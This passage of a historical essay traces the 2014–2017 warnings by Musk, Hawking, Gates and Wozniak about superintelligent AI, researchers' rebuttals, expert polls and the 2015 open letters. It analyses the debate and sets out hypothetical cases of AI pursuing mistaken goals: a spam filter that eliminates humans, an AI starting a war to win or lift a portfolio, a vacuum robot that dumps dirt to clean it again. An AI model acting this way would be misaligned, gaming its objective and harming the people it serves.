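The argument depends on machines both improving quickly and having mistaken goals. If they improved slowly, people could find and fix their mistakes along the way, and if their goals matched people's, rapid improvement would be welcome. The argument does not require the machines to be armed or hostile.

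### Musk in 2014

Musk ran the rocket company SpaceX and the electric car company Tesla. The website Emerj's dated list of his statements on AI includes a video from April 2014 in which he joked about *The Terminator*. On 17 June he told the business channel CNBC that he had put money into two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep an eye on the field. The presenters were surprised to hear him call AI dangerous. He brought up *The Terminator* again, pointing out that the people who built the machine had not expected what it did. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes this remark more fully. When the presenters asked what could be done, he said he didn't know.

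Musk's next statement was unprompted. On the night of 2 August in California, he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." He was comparing the scale of the danger and did not mention military uses of AI. In a second tweet, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, he also recommended *Our Final Invention*, a book on the same danger by the journalist James Barrat.

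Musk gave his fullest account of the argument at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco on 8 October. He described to the writer Walter Isaacson a machine that keeps improving itself and has a harmful "utility function", the quantity a program tries to maximise. Fortune (2014) reported his example of a program for getting rid of spam e-mail, which concludes that the best way is to get rid of humans. The crowd laughed, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk*.

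Musk's example probably came from the specialists. Stuart Armstrong, another member of Bostrom's institute, had told an interviewer about a superintelligent e-mail virus filter that kills everyone so that nobody can send a virus. Pasick had quoted him in the August article about Musk's tweets. Musk had been reading about the subject for months, though he could have thought of something so similar himself.

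Musk made his best-known remark two weeks later, on 24 October, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. Payne (2014) noted in *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event* that most of the questions were about space travel. Then someone in the audience asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI and whether it was nearly ready for use. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, he urged caution and said that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He added that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He then said "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and recalled stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is wrongly sure he can control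 the demon.

Musk did not mention weapons in that answer or explain why a machine would turn on its makers. His comparison of AI to a demon conveys overconfidence well enough, but it also suggests malice, though Bostrom's machine is dangerous without any.

In November Musk went much further in a comment on the website Edge. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most, and wrote that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast the field was moving. The comment soon disappeared, but *Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves the text. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reported that he had intended it to be private. Ten years later AI was far more capable, but no machine had caused the kind of catastrophe he feared.

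The reference to DeepMind mattered because few readers could check it. Musk had invested in the London laboratory before Google bought it in early 2014, so he may well have seen work that outsiders had not. DeepMind's founders also took the risks seriously. Demis Hassabis had told the BBC that he sold the company only on condition that nobody used its technology for military purposes.

### Hawking's answer to the BBC

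The sentence most often quoted from Hawking comes from a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He was there to talk about a new system that Intel had built to help him communicate. Motor neurone disease had taken away his speech, and the system used a basic form of AI, from the British company SwiftKey, to learn how he thought and suggest his next word. The reporter asked about AI because of that software, as he explained in BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*

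Hawking began his answer by saying that the primitive forms of AI that already existed had proved very useful. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) printed this remark just before his warning. Hawking went on to say that full AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans could not compete because biological evolution is slow. Although the reporter raised the subject, Hawking probably worded his answer carefully, since he composed his sentences slowly through a computer.

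According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking also talked about terrorists' use of the internet and his synthetic voice, which he refused to change because it had become his trademark. He did not mention weapons. The reporter's follow-up article discussed military AI, but only by citing a separate paper on robotic weapons by two Oxford academics.

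Scientists had heard the warning before. In *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, published two days after the broadcast, Dowe (2014) quoted Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI, who wrote in 1967 that very intelligent machines were not coming soon but that their dangers were very serious and deserved a lot of thought in advance. Dowe was glad that someone of Hawking's standing had revived the debate.

Hawking continued to express both hope and fear about AI. When Cambridge opened a new AI research centre in October 2016, he repeated that powerful AI might end humanity but said it could also be one of the best things ever to happen to us, The Conversation reported. A year later, he told *Wired* that AI might eventually replace humans altogether and become a new form of life, according to *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (Price, 2017).

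### Gates and Wozniak

Gates gave his warning on 28 January 2015, while answering questions from Reddit users. When one asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, he replied, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He wrote that machines would at first do a lot of jobs for us without being superintelligent, which should be good if we managed it well. A few decades after that, they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

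The user had brought up superintelligence and existential threats, and Gates had agreed, but he did not propose to slow anything down. In the same session he described a Microsoft project called Personal Agent, which would remember things for its users and help them decide what deserved their attention. When a Reddit user asked him again in March 2016 about the existential threat and about regulating AI, he said he had not seen any concrete proposal (Hutt, 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*).

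Views within Microsoft differed. A few days before Gates's session, Eric Horvitz, who had convened the Asilomar panel, said that he "fundamentally" did not think AI posed any great risk, as The Week's *Bill Gates* paraphrased him.

Wozniak changed his mind twice about whether computers would take over. In March 2015 he told the Australian Financial Review that he had long dismissed the idea but now had no doubt it would happen. GameSpot's *"The Future Is Scary and Very Bad for People," Apple Co-Founder Says* quotes his prediction that machines would think faster than us and get rid of "the slow humans" to run companies more efficiently. He also wondered whether people would end up as gods, family pets or ants.

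By June 2015, Wozniak had decided that it would be acceptable for humans to become the pets of intelligent machines. Fortune (2015) reported that he told a technology conference in Austin that machines would not be able to take charge for hundreds of years, and that by then they would be smart enough to know they had to preserve nature, including humans. Bostrom argues, to the contrary, that intelligence does not bring good values with it. Wozniak still signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in July, though supporting it did not require a fear of superintelligence.

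These warnings were not independent judgements. Wozniak cited Hawking and Musk, Gates cited Musk, and Musk cited Bostrom. Hawking had written his article with two fellow advisers to the Cambridge centre, which Bostrom also advised. Much of the agreement went back to the same few institutes, though to a newspaper reader it must have looked as if one eminent person after another had reached the same conclusion independently.

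### What was left of the argument

Most of the remarks were too short to include Bostrom's whole argument. Hawking, Musk and Gates all assumed that superhuman machines are possible, but some explained more than others why such machines would be dangerous.

| Remark | What prompted it | Does the machine improve itself? | Does it pursue a mistaken goal? | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and co-authors, April 2014 | A film | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, as a separate and nearer danger |
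| Musk on CNBC, June 2014 | Questions about his investments | Not mentioned | Hinted at, through *The Terminator* | Only through the film |
| Musk on Twitter, August 2014 | Bostrom's book | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only as a comparison |
| Musk at Vanity Fair, October 2014 | An interview on stage | Yes | Yes, in the spam example | No |
| Musk at MIT, October 2014 | A question from the audience | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
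| Hawking to the BBC, December 2014 | A question about his speech system | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Gates on Reddit, January 2015 | A question about superintelligence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| Wozniak, March 2015 | A newspaper interview | Not mentioned | Partly: efficient companies do without people | No |

The part about goals came across least clearly, although a machine's goals are what would make its intelligence dangerous. Hawking gave the BBC a different reason, that humans evolve too slowly to compete with machines. Musk explained the problem of goals properly at a Vanity Fair event, where the audience laughed, but left it out at MIT. People who heard only that a machine would become cleverer than us and destroy us had to guess why, and films had already shown them machines that hate or fear their makers. This probably made people more likely to confuse the warnings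 with concerns about killer robots.

Nerlich quotes Hawking as saying on another occasion that the real risk with AI is competence rather than malice, because a superintelligent machine will be very good at achieving its goals, and we are in trouble if those goals differ from ours. This is close to Bostrom's position.

### What the speakers knew and had at stake

Of the people who made these statements, only Russell was an AI specialist. He had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used by a large share of the world's AI students. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists. Their training was relevant to the article's claim that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, but it gave them no special insight into how soon anyone might build such a machine. AI researchers soon argued over how much weight to give the views of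 people outside their field.

Musk, Gates and Wozniak had experience in the technology industry and business interests in it. Musk's interests were the most complicated. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a dinner on 19 November 2014 at which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and several colleagues tried to talk Musk out of his fears. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, according to Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory. A few weeks later, Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

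Some critics thought that the alarm suited the industry. The Conversation's article on Hawking's 2016 speech argued that talk of extinction flatters technology leaders by casting them as people with the power to destroy or save humanity, and that it brings researchers generous funding. Emerj thought it somewhat unlikely that Musk wanted regulation in order to hold back Google and Facebook. At the dinner, he defended his view in private to people who disagreed with him, which counts against the idea that he was only performing for the public. The telephone call suggests that he feared a future superintelligence but saw no conflict in building the AI of the day. At a forum in China in March 2015, he told Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, that he was not against advancing AI but wanted far more effort to go into safety.

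### Musk on regulation and war in 2017

On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017) reported that he first asked some of the governors to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Later Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked with a grin whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk agreed that robots would do everything better than us, but he was more worried that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He wanted governments to regulate it before something went wrong.

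According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk said that until people see "robots going down the street killing people", they do not know how to react, because the danger seems so ethereal. He was explaining why the public was slow to worry, but he pictured the danger differently himself. In 2015 he had told CNN that a walking, talking robot would at least be obvious, while a vast intelligence in "a huge server bank in a dark vault" would not.

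That September, Musk linked the danger of war to the danger of losing control of AI. On 1 September the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He also spoke of dangers that were hard to predict, and promised that Russia would share its technology if it took the lead. Musk shared an article about the speech on 4 September and wrote that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. In a second tweet he added that one of the AIs, rather than a country's leaders, might start the war if it concluded that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win.

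He had used a similar idea in a 2016 film by the director Werner Herzog, imagining an investment program that bets on defence companies and then starts a war to raise the value of its portfolio (Fortune, 2016). In both cases, a machine pursues the goal people gave it by means they did not intend. The tweets added rivalry between countries, which Vinge had also expected to drive the technology forward.

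## How AI researchers answered the warnings

Four days after the BBC broadcast Hawking's interview, the news agency AFP published other academics' reactions in Ingham and Mollard's *Artificial intelligence* (2014). Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds University, did not expect full AI in his lifetime. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said Hawking had no evidence that technology would develop separately from humans. The two who agreed most clearly with Hawking were an anthropologist and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Readers could easily have concluded that the specialists were calm and only outsiders were afraid.

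That was too simple, but it shaped the argument for the next two years. AI researchers disputed the danger, and some also questioned whether physicists and entrepreneurs should be the ones announcing it.

### Was it too early to worry?

The most common objection was that the machines Hawking feared were too far away to matter. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were mistaking real progress in one part of AI for progress on the far harder job of building a machine that has intentions. Andrew Ng, who led research at Baidu and had sat on the Asilomar panel, said in March 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation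 on Mars. Yann LeCun of Facebook, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, described the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it".

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the case for concern does not assume that such machines are near. He wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted work to start early because they thought making such machines safe, like dealing with climate change, would take decades of research and coordination. Stuart Russell later answered Ng in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He thought AI research was more like a project to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

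Russell also liked to recall the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about timing, but it is one hand-picked case. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague, noted that researchers had been making predictions since 1956 that AI was 15 to 25 years away, and none had come true.

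The argument about dates reflected a deeper disagreement about whether machines would improve slowly enough for people to correct them along the way. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, thought most of the serious disagreement depended on this question.

### Would a clever machine have goals of its own?

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted his argument that a smart computer will not create its own goals. Allan Tucker of Brunel University made a similar point to AFP, saying that evolution gave humans a drive to survive and that it would be very difficult to build one into a machine.

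Muehlhauser and Russell both replied that Bostrom's machine would be dangerous because of the goal people gave it, so it needs neither a goal of its own nor a survival instinct.

Some of the sceptics were answering Musk's talk of a demon, or the *Terminator* films, rather than Bostrom's book. Etzioni still had a point, because Bostrom's argument depends on a machine that makes plans and carries them out, and a program can be very good at answering questions without doing that. Somebody would have to choose to build a machine that plans and acts. Companies have since done so, and now sell AI agents that work for hours on a task without asking what to do next.

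### Would alarm harm research?

AI researchers had a professional reason to dislike any excitement about AI. In the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, periods now called "AI winters", funders lost faith in the field after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Predictions of doom exaggerate what machines can do as much as sales talk does.

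The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, made the same complaint more rudely. In January 2016 it gave its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, to "alarmists" who foresaw an AI apocalypse. It had named Hawking, Musk and Gates among these alarmists, and had also nominated the campaign to ban killer robots. The foundation argued that frightening the public would slow a technology that could raise productivity and wages.

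Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered this kind of argument in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns is not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity. Hawking, Musk and Gates had not asked anyone to stop AI research in their warnings of 2014 and early 2015, although Musk wanted some regulation.

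No AI winter followed the warnings. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, the sociologist Galanos (2023) cites an estimate that venture capital and private equity investment in AI more than tripled between 2013 and 2016. Investment might have grown faster without the warnings, but Galanos suggests that they could have helped, because bad publicity makes a little-known product better known.

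### The middle position

Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz took a position between alarm and dismissal in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015). They were most concerned about dangers that were already apparent, such as programming errors, cyberattacks, accidents when a machine hands control back to a person, and job losses. They also discussed machines that take instructions too literally, such as a self-driving car that goes 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked to get to the airport as quickly as possible.

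A self-driving car that misunderstood its passenger's instructions would be an example of Bostrom's problem of the badly worded goal, and such cars were nearly on the road. Dietterich and Horvitz doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, because there are mathematical limits on how efficiently any program can learn and reason. But researchers who wanted cars to understand their passengers could work on much the same problem as those who feared superintelligence.

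Several of the best-known sceptics took a similar position when interviewers pressed them. LeCun said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Horvitz told an American radio reporter that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Krakovna (2015) wrote in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, that researchers agreed that hype was bad and that research into risks was good. They did agree on this, but such general claims were easy to accept. Alexander described both sides as wanting "a couple of bright people" to start on the problem, which leaves open how many researchers it deserved.

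### Who was entitled to speak?

Ramez Naam opened his Marginal Revolution article by pointing out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, then quoted researchers who disagreed with them. Alexander replied with a list of ten living researchers who took superintelligence seriously, and added Turing and Good. The ten included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, a method in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton expected that human-level machines, if they came, would not be under our control.

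Some of the ten researchers on Alexander's list had been saying such things for years, so prominent figures did not introduce the idea to AI research. The list doesn't show how common the view was, because Alexander chose people because they held it, with suggestions from staff at two of the institutes worried about AI. Not all ten were afraid; the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to machines replacing humans.

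A commenter compared AI researchers to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, because people who are optimistic about an idea are more likely to make a career of it. Alexander answered that one cannot dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, since that leaves nobody to trust. Muehlhauser raised a more difficult concern, that people who build search engines and self-driving cars are not experts at long-term forecasting. They learn from their training what current systems can do and where they fail, but much less about what AI will be like in 2050.

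*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) examines the prominent figures as "prestigious commentators". According to its abstract, the paper compiles a chronology of their press statements from 2014 to 2018 and traces their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls them "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in other fields whose knowledge of AI is questionable, and concludes that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. The 2023 thesis names Hawking, Musk, Gates and Tegmark, and describes AI researchers as relatively silent, with a few exceptions.

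Russell is an exception that is hard to dismiss, because he co-wrote the article that began the run of warnings in 2014. Ng, Brooks, LeCun and Etzioni also spoke publicly. It is more accurate to say that prominent figures chose the subject and most specialists then had to respond to it. A chronology also shows only who spoke first. An official who cited Hawking might have written about AI anyway, given how fast the technology was moving.

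In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos suggests why the specialists were reticent. Those who worked on neural networks had long avoided the label "AI", partly because they feared raising unrealistic expectations, while the older school remembered the AI winters and avoided talk of doom. Galanos recommends giving AI experts a larger part in policymaking. This might not make the debate more sober, since many of the 25 British specialists Galanos interviewed admitted exaggerating a little to win funding.

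### Two polls and their headlines

Researchers had long been divided. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll from 2012 and 2013, before Hawking or Musk had made any widely reported warnings about AI. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents when it would exist, how soon superintelligence would follow, and how likely the long-run effect on humanity was to be extremely good, good, neutral, bad or extremely bad. On average, respondents gave bad and extremely bad outcomes a combined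 probability of 31 per cent.

Two thirds of the 170 respondents had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and they put the probability of a bad outcome at about 35 per cent. Members of the Greek AI association put it at 19 per cent. Only 29 of the world's 100 most-cited AI authors replied, and they put it at 21 per cent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. To find out what others who had refused thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them by e-mail to answer, but only three did.

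In 2016, Etzioni polled AAAI fellows, distinguished researchers honoured by the association. His only question was when we would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the answers. Etzioni treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review ran his article under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

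Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone in his poll whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was counted among the unworried. They wrote that, by the same logic, nobody should worry about climate change. They said an equally fair headline for Etzioni's results would be that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

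| | Müller and Bostrom | Etzioni, from AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 549 people in four groups | 193 AAAI fellows |
| Replies | 170 (31%) | 80 (41%) |
| Machine in question | As good as a typical human at most professions, then superintelligence | Superintelligence only |
| Asked about harm? | Yes | No |
| Main result | Even odds by 2040 (median); 31% chance of a bad outcome (mean) | Within 10 years 0%; 10–25 years 7.5%; more than 25 years 67.5%; never 25% |
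| A frightening headline | Experts see a one-in-three chance that AI ends badly | Three in four experts expect superintelligence |
| A soothing headline | Top AI scientists expect more good than harm | Nine in ten experts see no superintelligence for 25 years |

All four headlines match the numbers. Even the answers of the 29 most-cited authors could be presented as reassuring or alarming. Muehlhauser reported that they gave existential catastrophe only an 8 per cent chance on average. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of them, which may mean as few as 15 people, saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

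The polls hardly contradict each other. The most-cited authors gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and only a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years. Anyone who held both views would have chosen "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form. Etzioni replied to Dafoe and Russell in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

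### How expert opinion has changed

Two of the most respected people in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, were not among those who raised the alarm in 2014. LeCun cited Bengio then as saying that there was quite a bit of time. Hinton and Bengio later changed sides, and in May 2023 both signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

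After that, it was clear that people within the field were worried too. But LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", according to The Living Library. Because the three disagree, their credentials cannot settle the question.

People who doubt the warnings have since been accused of ignorance themselves. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compared them with people who reject other scientific findings, and proposed ways to reduce their doubts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how much AI experts knew about the arguments and found that the least worried knew the least about such ideas. About 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for why Bostrom's machine would gather resources whatever its goal.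 About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people generally overstated those risks.

They may be calm because they don't know the arguments, but people who find an argument silly also have little reason to study it. Field's sample is also weak. Only 111 of the 1,090 people he wrote to replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came through a fellowship in AI safety.

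Larger surveys began with AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran among machine learning researchers. The 2023 edition surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority of very high answers raised the mean.

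Wording also strongly affected the answers in this survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but put the same chance of full automation of all occupations at 2116, though it is hard to see what would take the extra seventy years. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey. Such a large change in twelve months makes a survey from 2023 a poor guide to opinion now. Yet Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the 2023 survey in November 2026 as the measure of what researchers think.

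In *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers of a newer expert panel reported that its members gave, on average, a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would outdo any human software engineer and find cures for cancer by itself. People still argue over what expert polls mean, and one reader disputed this summary of the panel's answers.

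### Predictions of slow progress

The sceptics of 2014 were mostly wrong about the pace. AFP reported that some experts thought "true" AI, which it loosely defined as a machine that can pass itself off as human or think creatively, was decades away at best. Chatbots now pass for people in typed conversation. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The following month, the evaluation group METR reported that public models can complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

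In 2006, at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent of those voting said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years. Many forecasters already consider the second group's estimate too cautious. People who expected faster progress have recently made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. They were typically junior AI professionals who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

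The fellows Etzioni surveyed have not been proved wrong. None of the 80 expected superintelligence within ten years, and it did not arrive in that time. Those who answered "more than 25 years" will be wrong only if it arrives before 2041. Fast progress removes the most popular reason for ignoring Hawking's warning about the end of the human race, but it does not show that he was right.

Sceptics have therefore had to find other reasons for doubt. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some authors assumed that machines would become conscious, and few considered who owns the computers or which institutions would have to let the machines take over. The three reviewers want attention to shift from the worst imaginable outcome to how companies and governments use AI now. Their criticism of those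 papers is persuasive, but they left out the books and blogs where people such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky made most of the case, and neither Bostrom's argument nor Russell's requires a conscious machine.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan concede much more than Ng and Brooks, who had told the public that the machines were a long way off. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proofs and code, and open-ended ones where it cannot. They also expect people and organisations to change slowly, and think this will limit AI's effects more than the limits of its abilities will. They argue that society has time to prepare for machines that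 are already here, and should use that time.

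## The open letters of 2015 and 2017

Many of the AI researchers and prominent figures who were contradicting each other in the newspapers signed the same open letter in January 2015. The signatories included Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who both thought the fear of superintelligence was overdone, as well as Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In July 2015, researchers released a letter calling for a ban on some autonomous weapons, and in August 2017 the founders of about a hundred technology companies wrote to the UN about the same weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark had co-founded, published all three letters on its website.

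### How an open letter works

A few people write an open letter to a government or a profession, hoping that everyone else will read it too. They usually collect well-known names in private, so that the letter already carries weight when it appears, and then invite the public to sign online. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) describes how the Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publishing a later letter. The institute hosted the weapons letter of July 2015 and checked the signatures, according to its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The institute says it counts a signature as verified if it has been in direct contact with the signer or can point to a public declaration.

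Readers often cannot tell who wrote an open letter and who only signed it. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) made this complaint about the weapons letter in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*. They suspected that its writers had negotiated over the wording, because they saw tensions in its argument.

A signature is also a poor guide to what the signer thinks. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signers of the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and 37 answered. Almost none had much hope of a pause. They had signed to make developers, regulators and the public pay attention. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who had also signed the January 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line" of the 2023 one. The 2023 letter was far more contentious, so its signers probably had more to disagree with, but people had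 the same reason to sign both.

Famous supporters help get an open letter into the news, but they can also make it less clear who is behind it. The organisers' press release for the weapons letter, published on Robohub as *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), listed Hawking, Musk and Steve Wozniak separately as "other endorsers". A week later, Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* counted all three among some 1,500 AI, robotics and technology researchers who had signed.

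### January 2015: a request for research

The January letter came out of a meeting of about 70 researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, that began on 2 January. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer, paid part of the cost. The organisers invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists discussions of jobs, law and how soon human-level AI might arrive. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and Bart Selman spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Participants discussed military systems on the last morning, along with self-driving cars and financial software.

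By 11 January, over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers had signed the resulting letter, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). In the short letter, the signatories state that AI is progressing steadily and that its potential benefits are huge, and they recommend more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", so that it does what people want. The phrase "potential pitfalls" is the closest they come to a warning. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the full text, which does not mention extinction, superintelligence or weapons and contains no call to stop or regulate anything.

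LeCun and Bostrom could therefore both sign the letter, for different reasons. Selman, who contributed to it, told Popular Science for *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that its purpose was to calm press hysteria about superintelligence and draw attention to more immediate problems. On 15 January, Musk promised $10 million for the research and said that civilisation might not recover from some of the possible outcomes. The magazine then added a note that it had underplayed either the institute's interest in superintelligence or Musk's panic.

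Most of the letter's substance was in an attached list of research topics. The later published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), divides the technical work into four parts: proving that a system meets its specification, making sure that the specification is what people want, keeping out attackers, and letting humans correct the system once it is running.

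A proof of safety shows that a machine's behaviour will meet certain requirements if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Even a flawless proof can fail to protect anyone, because the assumptions may be false or somebody may have chosen the wrong requirement. The second failure is Bostrom's problem of the badly worded goal, and it can occur even in a machine that nobody fears. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again for ever, so the owner should have asked for a clean floor instead.

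The long-term topics extend the same work to machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks. A machine that rewrites itself should first prove that the new version is safe. But Gödel's incompleteness theorems, results in mathematical logic from 1931, rule out the obvious way of using a powerful formal system to prove that a similar one is reliable. Russell and colleagues argued that even a small chance of such machines justifies a modest investment, just as people insure their homes against fire, though they did not claim that such machines were likely.

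The list includes open questions about whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war, whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, whether states could enforce one, and how they should define "meaningful human control". These questions were still in the version that *AI Magazine* published at the end of 2015, months after Russell and Tegmark had helped to launch a public call for a ban. People can consistently want a treaty before they know how to write it, but the July letter did not mention that these questions were unsettled.

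The January letter had over 8,000 signatures by the time Russell and colleagues published their list. The institute's page now shows 11,251, without separating AI researchers from others. *AI Magazine* also printed the letter, as *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), under the names of ten people. All ten worked in AI, and neither Musk nor Hawking was among them.

### July 2015: a call for a ban

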